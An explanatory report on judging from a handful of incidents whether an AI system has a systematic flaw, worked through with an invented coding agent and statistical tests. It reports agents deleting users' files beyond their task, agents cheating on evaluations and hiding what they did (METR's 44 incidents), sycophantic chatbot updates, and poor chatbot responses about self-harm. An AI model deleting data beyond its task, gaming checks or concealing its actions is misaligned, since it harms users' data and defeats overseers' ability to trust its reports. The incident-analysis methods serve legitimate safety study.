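# Inferring systematic model flaws from only a handful of incidents

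## What it means for a few failures to be systematic

Widely used AI systems occasionally fail in serious ways. For example, a chatbot might give someone dangerous advice, or a coding agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) might wipe a disk. This report uses "incident" for an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm or a serious breach of its intended behaviour. After the first few incidents, someone at the developer, a customer or a regulator has to judge whether they come from a systematic flaw or are just the bad luck to expect from any system that rarely fails but has millions of users. A systematic flaw is a property of the model that makes failure much more likely under conditions that people can describe and that can recur.

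Drug regulators face the same problem with the side effects of new medicines, as do engineers with machines that rarely break down and makers of self-driving cars with crashes. Much of the method comes from these fields, because the study of AI incidents is young. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the analysis of a single incident, which reconstructs what happened and why, from analysis across many incidents, which looks for patterns. It lists whether to count repeats of one failure as one incident or several as an open problem. Three or four similar failures fit neither kind of analysis well, because they are too many to study as a single incident and too few to rely on statistics alone.

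### A running example

In an invented example, a company's coding agent deleted a user's data four times without being asked over 8 million sessions. The company then released a new version, which did the same three times in its first 2 million sessions. The observed rate rose from 0.5 to 1.5 deletions per million sessions.

Real cases look similar. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that in July 2026 three developers described separate deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. One of them, Joey Kudish, said that the agent finished his task correctly and then started a cleanup. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records the account of another user, startup founder Matt Shumer, who lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory, also during a cleanup.

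### Why the same input can succeed and fail

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random according to those probabilities, as *AlignCoder* (2026) describes. A long agent session contains thousands of these random picks, and an early one can change everything that follows. The same request can therefore succeed a thousand times and end in an empty folder the next time.

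A model's answers can vary randomly and still heavily favor one value. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Someone who had asked only once could not have told whether the answer was a fixed habit, a strong tendency or a fluke.

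*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure rates above zero in every configuration tested, with the prompt and all settings held constant. A single run of a prompt can only give a rate of 0 or 1. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 samples per prompt and setting, and its estimated failure rates were near zero after a few runs and stabilized only after more. A prompt that fails 3% of the time produces no failures in ten runs about 74% of the time, so a short test usually misses the problem.

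Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, so every run should be identical. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) found such runs reproducible for most tasks but not all. With sampling on, one model's results were close to those at temperature zero for two of the random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws), but its performance collapsed with another seed.

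Engineers often rerun the session where the deletion happened only once, then close the ticket if nothing is deleted. This is unsafe because they learn very little from one clean rerun. If the session fails 15% of the time, a single rerun will look fine 85% of the time.

### Three questions

People who ask whether some failures are systematic are usually asking three questions at once: whether the failure rate has risen, whether there is a trigger (inputs or circumstances under which the failure recurs), and whether the cause lies in the model or in its tools, instructions and users. A systematic flaw requires a trigger and a cause in the model, but not a higher failure rate.

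A change in how people use a model can raise its failure rate even if the model is no worse. Suppose both versions of the invented agent delete data only in sessions where the user has granted unrestricted access, at a rate of 2.5 per million such sessions. Users granted that access in 20% of sessions with the old version and 60% with the new one, perhaps because they trust the new one more. The old version would then average four deletions in 8 million sessions and the new one three in 2 million, which is triple the rate and matches what the company saw.

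A steady rate can also hide a flaw. If the new version had deleted data only once in its 2 million sessions, it would have matched the old rate. But its developers might have fixed the old fault and introduced a new one that put ten sessions at risk and deleted data in one of them. A chart of failure rates would not show the change. The old version's four deletions may also have had their own trigger that nobody looked for.

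Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of an agent's failures into system factors (training, standing instructions, the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. Cognitive errors come last in the chain, and the other factors bring them about. One of their examples is a customer-support agent that normally looks up a user's order history but gives generic advice whenever a rate limit blocks the lookup. That failure has a repeatable trigger, but retraining the model would be an odd way to fix it.

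In two incidents in 2025, a chatbot suddenly began behaving strangely for all its users, but the causes appear to have differed. In April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI suspected that several training changes had each looked beneficial but had done harm in combination. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations because somebody had added an instruction to its system prompt.

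Failures in coding agents have more possible sources. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* traced one source of complaints about Codex, the company's coding agent, to the sampling code around the model, a fault that affected under 0.25% of sessions. It also describes reports of the model deleting and re-creating a file when an edit failed to apply. This works unless something outside the model interrupts the agent between the two steps, so a user loses the file only when the model's habit and an interruption coincide. Sometimes it is also unclear which model was running. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, an automatic safety mechanism had switched the session to a different model before the directory was deleted.

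For the GPT-5.6 deletions, OpenAI answered the three questions very unevenly and was most specific about the trigger. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, that the deletions "most commonly" occurred when the user had enabled full access and was running Codex without a sandbox (a walled-off area that keeps an agent away from the rest of the machine). The model then tried to redefine $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to create a temporary directory, and deleted the personal folder by mistake. OpenAI told the public almost nothing about the rate. It had looked into "a handful of reports" and considered the failure extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, but its statement gave no number of sessions and no figure for the previous model. Sottiaux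 described the cause as a mistake by the model, yet the remedies listed in Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* all act on the model's surroundings: new wording in the developer message, a push toward safer permission settings and additional safeguards.

### Diffuse and triggered failure

The simplest account of the invented agent's three deletions is that every session carries the same tiny risk, 1.5 in a million, whatever the user is doing. Call this diffuse failure. It produces three deletions per 2 million sessions on average, though often not exactly three. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when events are rare, independent of one another and have a known average *m*. The chance of exactly *k* events is

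P(k) = mᵏ · e⁻ᵐ / k!

If the average is three deletions, 22% of such periods have exactly three, 5% have none, and 8% have six or more.

Now suppose that 20 of the 2 million sessions shared a trigger, such as a project folder that is really a link to a folder elsewhere on the disk. (This trigger is invented but plausible, since SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns links of this kind.) The agent has a 15% chance of deleting data in each of those 20 sessions and never deletes data in the others. The average number of deletions is again three. Any number of triggered sessions between 20 and 2 million would give the same average if the deletion rate were adjusted to match.

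| Sessions at risk | Chance of failure in each | Average failures | Chance of exactly three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 (all of them) | 0.00015% | 3 | 22.4% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 | 22.4% |
| 300 | 1% | 3 | 22.5% |
| 20 | 15% | 3 | 24.3% |

Even the small advantage in the last row arises only because the number of trigger sessions is fixed at 20, whereas in practice it varies. If it follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 20, then the number of deletions follows a Poisson distribution with an average of three, the same as for diffuse failure. The number of deletions, however large, could then not distinguish the two accounts. The exception is a trigger that comes in bunches, because one user retries the same job ten times or a software update brings the trigger to everyone on the same day. Failures then cluster more than a Poisson distribution predicts, and the dates and names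 attached to the cases, rather than their number, become informative.

If the failures have a trigger, a user who meets it has a 15% chance of losing data, 100,000 times the average, and everyone else is safe. The company can then look for the trigger and block it. It also has reason to act quickly, because if a popular tool began creating linked folders in 1% of sessions, the next 2 million sessions would bring about 3,000 deletions.

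The risk of failure is not perfectly uniform across sessions. A session spent correcting the spelling in a manual, for example, offers few occasions to delete a database. There is also some direct evidence that failures depend on the task. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) examined five sampled answers to each of 1,670 programming tasks. Among the tasks with at least one failure, 38–53% showed more than one kind of failure. When the failure labels were shuffled at random between tasks, the share rose to 61–80%, which means that failures of the same kind cluster in particular tasks. These were everyday coding errors, vastly more common than a wiped disk, so the pattern may not hold for one-in-a-million events. Still, it suggests that the practical questions are how concentrated the risk is and whether anyone can describe where it is concentrated.

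### Weighing the evidence

Investigators come to a case with some belief about whether there is a trigger. That is the prior probability, and the posterior probability is what they should believe once they have taken the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio connects the two. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, and in terms of odds the rule is simple:

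posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the company's engineers know from earlier releases that about one new version in five introduces a trigger for deletions, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A count of three has a probability of 24.3% with the 20-session trigger and 22.4% with diffuse failure at the same average. The likelihood ratio is 1.08, so the probability of a trigger rises only from 20% to 21%.

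Suppose the logs show that all three sessions involved linked folders, which only 1% of ordinary sessions do. Diffuse failure would produce that match one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), whereas a linked-folder trigger guarantees it, so the likelihood ratio is a million. That ratio is too high if the engineers were looking for anything the three sessions had in common. If they checked 1,000 unrelated features, each present in 1% of sessions, the chance of at least one accidental match would be about one in a thousand, and the ratio would fall to roughly 1,000, which is still strong evidence. If each feature were present in 20% of sessions, about eight of the 1,000 would match in all three logs by luck, so finding a match would no longer be evidence of a trigger.

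The reported GPT-5.6 cases all lacked a working sandbox, but this is little evidence about the model, because a sandbox would have protected the user's files whatever the model tried to do. The attempt to redefine $HOME is much better evidence, provided that few ordinary sessions include such an attempt. The trigger could also be described as "cleaning up", which fits both Shumer's case and Kudish's. If that is the trigger, far more sessions are at risk.

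A small number of incidents also leaves the failure rate uncertain. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95 times in 100. When three events are observed, the interval for the expected number of events runs from about 0.6 to 8.8.

Any rule for reacting to so little data will sometimes flag a sound release and sometimes miss a worse one. Suppose the company investigates whenever a new version deletes data at least once in 2 million sessions. At the old rate, it should expect one deletion in that many sessions, so a version no worse than the old one would be investigated 63% of the time. A version three times as bad would be missed only 5% of the time. If the company waits for five deletions instead, false alarms drop to 0.4% and misses rise to 82%. More data would reduce both error rates, but more users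 would lose their files while the company collected it.

To learn whether the rate has risen, the company needs a case definition (a written rule for what counts as an unrequested deletion) and the exposure (the number of opportunities for one). A statistical test can then show how surprising three cases would be if the rate had not changed. Outsiders who don't know the exposure can only compare the mix of complaints about this product with the mix about others. Lesser mishaps, such as deletions that a user stopped in time, happen more often and may point to a trigger before the serious cases do. Engineers can test for a trigger directly by replay, which means running the model many times from the recorded state that preceded an incident. By changing one element at a time, they can learn whether the model, a tool or an instruction is responsible. The number of future failures then depends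 on how often the trigger occurs in real use, and further runs under the same trigger show whether a repair has worked. The company will probably have to decide whether to withdraw the new version before most of this work is finished. That decision depends on the size of the losses as well as their number, because one production database can be worth more than everything else the agent has deleted.

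## Defining a case and estimating the exposure

The invented company's count of three depends on how it defines an unrequested deletion. Suppose the logs also contain a session in which a user asked the agent to free up disk space and the agent deleted a folder of photographs, and another in which the agent overwrote a file instead of deleting it. Counting both would raise the new version's total from three cases to five. The company should therefore write its case definition before anyone counts, and apply the same definition to both versions.

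A workable definition of a case would be a session in which the agent removed or overwrote an existing file that neither the task nor the user's approval covered. The overwritten file then counts as a case, and so do the photographs unless the user had agreed to lose them. The definition does not consider whether the user had a backup, because that depends on the user and not on the model. It also does not require a linked folder, the suspected trigger, because requiring one would exclude every case that could prove the suspicion wrong.

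Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the definitions used in the EU's AI Act and by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, cover harm that has actually occurred. A deletion that the user reversed within a minute could count in the database but not under the other two definitions, so totals from different sources are not comparable.

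After investigators fix the case definition, they search for missed cases, remove duplicates, group linked failures, estimate the exposure, and collect comparable sessions that did not fail.

### Drawing the target around the shots

People who write the definition late tend to fit it to the cases they already have. Statisticians call this the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. EMFs.info's *A simple explanation of a common concept in epidemiology* gives an example in which two children get leukaemia and a third gets a brain tumour. Redefining the cluster as childhood cancer at that point adds a case but no new information.

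Narrowing a definition can mislead just as badly. Suppose all three of the new version's deletions and two of the old version's four happened during a cleanup. If the engineers read the three new cases and then define a case as a deletion during cleanup, the old count falls from four to two, and a threefold increase becomes a sixfold one. Cleanup may be the trigger, but the engineers can't confirm that with the same sessions that gave them the idea. They should test it on old logs that nobody has read, or on the next million sessions. They should also count from the day of release, because starting at the first deletion leaves out the weeks before it, when there were none.

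Some suspicious clusters of incidents deserve more credit than others. Gawande (1999), in *Cancer Cluster Myth*, notes that investigations of neighbourhood cancer clusters almost never find a cause, whereas people who suspect an outbreak of infectious disease repeatedly turn out to be right, as with the lung disease that struck American Legionnaires in Philadelphia in 1976. Chance produces many cancer clusters because cancer is common, covers many diseases and takes years to appear. Three deletions with the same odd sequence of commands, soon after a release, look more like the Legionnaires' outbreak, while three assorted complaints about lost work look more like a neighbourhood cancer cluster.

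### From reports to cases

Automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The company therefore needs to read support tickets as well as search its logs.

A log search for something this rare produces mostly false alarms. If the search program flags one in 1,000 harmless sessions, it will flag about 2,000 of the new version's 2 million sessions, and engineers will have to read them all to find a handful of real deletions. They also have to run the same search over the old version's 8 million sessions, or the new version will look worse partly because they searched it more thoroughly.

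Two independent searches can be used to estimate roughly how many cases both have missed. Suppose support tickets reveal two deletions and the log search reveals two, with one appearing in both, so three are known. The log search found one of the two deletions reported in tickets, so it apparently finds about half of all deletions. Since it found two, there are probably about four in total, with one still missing. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. The estimate is very rough with such small numbers, and it is too low if the same dramatic losses produce both a ticket and an obvious log entry.

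Duplicate entries, by contrast, raise the count. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry dated 6 November, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025), about seven lawsuits in California. A second entry, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), dated five days later, apparently covers the same seven. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of the same event can become a new entry. News reports must also be distinguished from incidents. The AI Incident Database's list for *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation* records the death of one 16-year-old as a single incident with nine reports.

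Linked failures need more care than duplicates because each one is a separate event. If one user lost a folder, reran the same job and lost another, the company has two losses but only one independent piece of evidence about how often its agent fails. The evaluation organisation METR found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages around the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but these shouldn't count as 1,200 independent failures.

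Grouping can go too far, though. If a case has the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one, the AI Incident Database calls it a "variant" and files it under the first reported incident, according to its page for *Incident 975*. This keeps a catalogue tidy, but if the coding company did the same, it would count three deletions caused by one flaw as one incident and lose the best evidence that the flaw is systematic. Keeping every case on its own row and adding a column that marks cases sharing a user, job or outage is safer. Analysts can then count rows to measure the total harm and groups to judge how surprising the failures are.

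### Estimating the exposure

Exposure should count only the occasions when the failure could have happened. A session in which the agent only answers questions cannot end in a deletion, so including such sessions makes the version with more of them look safer. To make the choice of occasions explicit, Mengesha and colleagues propose a question template they call SORT, which specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. For the coding agent, the question might be: among sessions with a given version (subject) in which the agent can delete files without asking (opportunity), how many end in an unrequested deletion (risk event) in the first 60 days after release (timeframe)?

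Answering this question requires an estimate of harm and an estimate of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for each into four tiers, and the weaker evidence limits how confident we can be in the answer. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Tier | Source of the number | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | The company's own session logs |
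| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Download figures and a survey of permission settings |
| 3 | Experts give a plausible range | Engineers at rival firms guess the number of sessions |
| 4 | Abstain | The guesses differ more than a hundredfold, or the experts cannot agree |

The figures for self-driving cars show how much a crash rate can depend on the exposure estimate. US operators must report crashes whether or not the press covers them, and the federal regulator recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The analysts had to estimate the industry's 2025 mileage by scaling up from that of Waymo, the largest operator. For Waymo's share of the industry, they averaged its 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports. This gave 187 million miles for 2025 and an estimated fall from 9.4 crashes per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025.

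Using 49% alone would have given about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using 68% would have given about 7.5. The rate falls with either figure, so the conclusion holds. But 68% is an odd figure to use, because a company's share of crashes matches its share of miles only if its cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The same paper's main case study covers conversations where US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many of these conversations each year the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them. They had a language model check the AI Incident Database for matching entries. It found two in 2024, with a harm count of two, and 12 in 2025, with a harm count of 10,014 to 110,025.

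Almost all of the increase comes from two of the 12 entries, not from chatbots becoming thousands of times more dangerous in a year. Six entries were individual cases, three were safety tests in which chatbots had given bad responses, and three were composite reports, each covering a whole class of events. The two entries behind the increase are both composite reports. One appears to be Incident 975, about "at least 10,000 AI chatbots" that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm and the sexualization of minors. The other is Incident 1253, OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of distress. Judging from the round numbers, the first probably added 10,000 to both ends of the range, and the second as much as 100,000 to the top. The other ten entries would then total between 14 and 25.

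Neither composite measures the quantity in question. According to CyberScoop, whose article is the only report filed under Incident 975, the 10,000 were chatbots advertised as sexualized, minor-presenting personas, so the figure counts chatbots rather than conversations, and mostly a different harm. OpenAI's estimate covers users worldwide, regardless of what the chatbot said to them. When Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates by hand from their results for the OECD's monitor, the 77 matches for 2025 fell to three cases with a harm count of four, and the eight matches for 2024 fell to one. Under their procedure, analysts should abstain when either year has fewer than three full matches. The AI Incident Database had two for 2024, but they still describe the database counts as consistent in direction with their main estimate.

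Mengesha and colleagues built that main estimate from other sources. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to all US chatbot users, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then assumed that chatbots had responded badly in 60% of them until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. This gave 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total harm therefore rose while the rate fell from 60% to 33% of conversations, a combination they label "mitigating". After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the exposure, they gave that label a weight of 58.6%. They gave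 9.8% to the finding that both the rate and the exposure were rising, and the rest to "unclassifiable".

The absolute failure rates are probably far too high to represent ordinary use, because they come from OpenAI's tests with challenging conversations, which OpenAI warns it chose for their high likelihood of producing bad responses. The decline is more believable, since OpenAI also estimates that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65% as it introduced the improved model and other safeguards. But these are all one company's measurements of its own product, and OpenAI cautions that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can shift the numbers considerably.

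### How reporting distorts a comparison

A failure reaches a public database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that an AI system was involved, records it and reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Mengesha and colleagues describe these six filters. If each let half the cases through, fewer than 2% would reach the database. Losses on that scale are realistic. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 4.8% of people who fall for mass-market scams report it to a public authority or to a Better Business Bureau, a private US organisation that handles consumer complaints.

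Under-reporting does not bias a comparison of two versions if it affects both equally, though it leaves fewer cases to work with. It does bias the comparison if users report a larger share of incidents in one version than in the other. This could happen if the company added a "report a problem" button with the new version, and the share of deletions that users report rose from one in four to three in four. The old version's four reports would then represent 16 deletions in 8 million sessions, and the new version's three reports would represent four deletions in 2 million sessions. Both versions would have the same rate, two deletions per million sessions, and the apparent tripling of the rate would be entirely due to the button.

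Reporting delay usually makes the newer version look safer than it is. A user may not open the missing folder for weeks, whereas reports about the old version have had months to arrive. If only 60% of the eventual reports about the new version have arrived, three known cases suggest an eventual total of five. Mengesha and colleagues' software waits three months before counting a period as complete. A company with a possibly dangerous product can't wait that long, but it can compare the new version's cases with those it had heard about when the old version had been out for the same number of days.

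Publicity tends to inflate the number of reports about whichever version is in the news. Users who read about deleted files check their own folders, and they blame the agent for losses they would previously have blamed on themselves. Public databases amplify the effect. Mengesha and colleagues report that most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles they happen to read, and 123 named people supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The company can guard against this bias by dating each case by when the deletion happened and separating reports that arrived before the first news story from later ones. Searching both versions' logs in the same way avoids the bias, at least for failures that the logs record.

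### Sessions that did not fail

A well-known example of studying failures alone comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed shortly after launch on 28 January 1986. The night before, managers at NASA and at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, discussed whether cold weather could stop the O-rings, the flexible seals in the boosters' joints, from working. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, they compared only the flights on which O-rings had shown heat damage or leaks. Those flights had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious link between temperature and damage. The link between cold and damage appears when the undamaged flights are included.

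| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring trouble | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

All four cold flights had trouble, which suggests that temperature mattered. Counting only the seven troubled flights, four cold and three warm, obscures this. If temperature had made no difference, those seven would have included all four of the coldest flights only about once in 300 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose its dividing line after the accident. But Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had already raised the suspicion about temperature after a cold launch in January 1985, as the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* recounts.

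That lecture is a reply to Edward Tufte, a writer on statistical graphics, who blamed Thiokol's engineers for not drawing the full plot. According to the lecture, the engineers had tried to get the launch temperatures for all the flights but did not have them, and Tufte counted the wrong thing. The engineers feared hot gas leaking past the seals, and the leak was massive on the 53°F flight but slight on a 75°F one. Anyone who recorded only whether gas had leaked would have counted the two flights as equal and taken the warm one as proof that cold was not to blame. A case definition for the coding agent should likewise record how much the agent deleted as well as whether it deleted anything.

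The coding company needs the same kind of data on ordinary sessions, and it has to keep those logs before it knows it will need them. The earlier finding that linked folders appear in only 1% of ordinary sessions could not have come from the three failures. The company also has to choose which ordinary sessions to compare with the failures. Suppose linked folders appear in 1% of all sessions but in 8% of those in which the agent cleans up files. If all three deletions happened during cleanups, they should be compared with other cleanups, and the chance that all three would involve linked folders by coincidence rises from one in a million to about one in 2,000.

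### METR's 44 incidents

In medicine, a case series describes a set of patients with no comparison group. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the closest equivalent for AI agents. It lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, collected for METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report.

Eighteen of them come from METR's own tests of what models can do. Its staff had found more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating, and after a quick review they kept the ones that seemed most interesting. For another 24, METR had an AI agent search public documents and included every individual incident described in enough detail. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which are its reports on models' abilities and risks, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last two anonymously.

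Counting the incidents by developer would make Anthropic's models look the most dangerous, but they may top the list mainly because Anthropic published more. The proportions within the list are also unsafe to generalise from. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overstepped its task and took some step to hide what it had done, but reviewers looking for interesting cases may well have preferred those with deception. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

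The list is strong evidence that these behaviours exist. In five incidents the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, and one well-documented transcript is enough to show that an agent can do that. We can't estimate from the list how often agents do it, because nobody knows how many comparable sessions the 44 incidents came from. METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To calculate rates from those logs, the companies would also have to record how many sessions gave their agents the opportunity to misbehave.

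## Testing a small count against chance

At the old version's rate, the invented company would have expected one unrequested deletion in the new version's first 2 million sessions, but it counted three. With one expected, the Poisson formula gives a 36.8% chance of no deletions, 36.8% of one and 18.4% of two, which leaves 8.0% for three or more.

That 8.0% is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. Researchers often reject chance as an explanation only when the p-value is below 5%, so by that convention the company has not shown that the new version is worse. A fourth deletion would have lowered the p-value to 1.9% and reversed that conclusion, which is a good reason not to take the 5% threshold too seriously.

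### An uncertain baseline

The 8.0% is too low because the calculation treats the old rate as known, when it comes from only four deletions. A conditional test avoids this by taking the total number of failures as given and examining how they divide between the two versions. *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (2017) explains that if two counts each follow a Poisson distribution, then given their total, either one follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses.

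The company has seven deletions in all, and the new version had 20% of the sessions. If the versions are equally safe, each deletion had a 20% chance of falling in the new version's sessions. The chance that at least three of the seven did so is

1 − 0.8⁷ − 7 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶ − 21 × 0.2² × 0.8⁵ = 14.8%

where the subtracted terms are the chances of none, one and two.

This test is conservative. Seven deletions can be split between the two versions in only eight ways, so the p-value jumps from 14.8% for three in the new version to 3.3% for four. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) notes that conditional tests generally miss more real differences than the best alternatives do, and that a variant called the mid-p value comes close to those alternatives. The mid-p value counts only half the probability of the exact result observed, which gives 9.1% for three deletions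 in the new version.

Waiting for more data on the new version has limited value because the comparison would still depend on the old version's four deletions. If the new version kept deleting data at its present rate, it would reach nine deletions after 6 million sessions, and the conditional test would still give 5.1%.

A range is more useful here than a yes-or-no test result. For three deletions in 2 million sessions, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.31 to 4.4 deletions per million sessions. Three or more deletions would have a 2.5% chance at the lower rate, as would three or fewer at the upper rate. The interval includes the old rate of 0.5, but also rates more than eight times as high. If we also allow for uncertainty in the old rate, the new version could be anywhere from less than half as dangerous as the old one to about 18 times as dangerous. The company hasn't shown that the new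 version is worse, but it also can't tell its customers that the new version is just as safe.

The same reasoning applies when no failures have occurred. If there are none in *n* sessions, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The number is three because an expected count of 3.0 would produce no failures only 5% of the time. If the new version had deleted nothing in its 2 million sessions, its true rate could still have been 1.5 per million, three times the old one. The company would need 6 million sessions without a deletion to lower the limit to the old rate of 0.5 per million. Ten thousand test sessions without a deletion before release would have ruled out only rates above 300 per million.

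### From a p-value to a probability

A p-value of 8.0% is calculated by assuming that nothing has changed, so it isn't the probability that nothing has changed. To estimate that probability, the company needs likelihood ratios and prior odds.

| Hypothesis | Expected deletions | Chance of exactly three | Likelihood ratio against no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 6.1% | 1 |
| Threefold rise | 3 | 22.4% | 3.7 |
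| Tenfold rise | 10 | 0.8% | 0.12 |

Three users losing their files is 3.7 times as likely if the rate has tripled as it is if the rate hasn't changed. It is 8 times as likely with no change as with a tenfold rise, because a version that bad would probably have wiped far more than three users' files by now.

Suppose that before the release the engineers thought there was a 10% chance that the new version would triple the deletion rate and a 90% chance that it would leave the rate unchanged. Their prior odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3.7 gives odds of about 0.41 to 1, or a probability of 29%. The three deletions have nearly tripled the probability of a rise, but no change is still more likely. A prior probability of 1% would have risen to 3.6%, and one of 50% to 79%.

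No other size of rise would give a ratio above 3.7, because a threefold rise predicts exactly the number of deletions that occurred. The calculation also treats the old rate as known. Under the conditional calculation, which does not, the evidence for a threefold rise weakens to 2.6 to 1 and the 29% falls to 22%. The evidence against a tenfold rise almost disappears, at 1.3 to 1, because the old version may have been unlucky to delete data four times and the new one lucky to do so only three times.

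The 29% is the probability that the rate has tripled, not the probability of a systematic flaw.

### How easily the answer changes

Publicity alone could overturn this result. If news coverage doubled the share of the new version's deletions that reached the company, the company should expect two reports even if the agent were no worse, and it would get three or more 32% of the time. Three reports would then be twice as likely if the deletion rate had not changed as if it had tripled. The engineers' 10% probability of a threefold rise would fall to 5% instead of rising to 29%.

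A doubling is plausible. Gendreau and Potenza (2014), in *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists*, studied reports to the US drug regulator about a class of drugs for Parkinson's disease. In 2005 and 2006, well-publicised research linked these drugs to hypersexuality and other compulsive behaviour. Reports about the drugs that mentioned hypersexuality or related behaviour rose from 4 in 2004 to 30 in 2007. Total reports about the drugs also rose, from 927 to 2,345, so publicity may not explain the whole increase.

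The company probably watches for other failures too, such as leaked passwords, faked test results and runaway bills. If it tracks 50 types of failure and should expect one case of each, about four types (50 × 8.0%) will reach three cases by luck, and there is a 98% chance that at least one will. Somebody will notice those types and ask how likely three cases were. The answer is 8.0% for a single type, but that figure doesn't account for the 49 others that could have prompted the same question.

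The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of comparisons. *Integrated pharmacovigilance assessment of drug-associated cholangitis* uses it in searching the US regulator's database for drugs linked to inflamed bile ducts. With 50 failure types, the company's threshold would drop from 5% to 0.1%, and a failure type would need six cases to pass it. But a failure type whose true rate had tripled would reach six cases only 8% of the time. The correction suits a researcher who wants to avoid publishing a false finding. A company that can read three logs in an afternoon would do better to investigate every type that reaches three cases, knowing that about four will be false alarms. If the engineers had named data deletion before the release as the one failure they feared from this version, they would need no correction.

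### Coincidental reports in drug safety

Drug regulators regularly receive a few reports of a rare illness among people taking a drug, some of whom would have fallen ill anyway. *False-positives in spontaneous reporting* (Bégaud and colleagues, 1994) gives a method for calculating how many such coincidental reports to expect. The method multiplies the background risk of the illness by the number of patients treated and the share of cases that doctors report. The Poisson distribution then gives the largest number of reports that chance could plausibly produce.

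The table applies this method to toxic epidermal necrolysis, which makes the skin detach, and agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. The background risks are ones that Gendreau and Potenza quote, but the patient numbers and the 10% reporting rate are invented. The last column gives the largest number of reports that has at least a 5% probability of being reached or exceeded by chance.

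| Event | Background risk per million | Patients or sessions | Share reported | Expected reports | Plausible maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis | 1.2 | 1 million | 10% | 0.12 | 1 |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis | 1.2 | 10 million | 10% | 1.2 | 3 |
| Agranulocytosis | 6 | 1 million | 10% | 0.6 | 2 |
| Agranulocytosis | 6 | 10 million | 10% | 6 | 10 |
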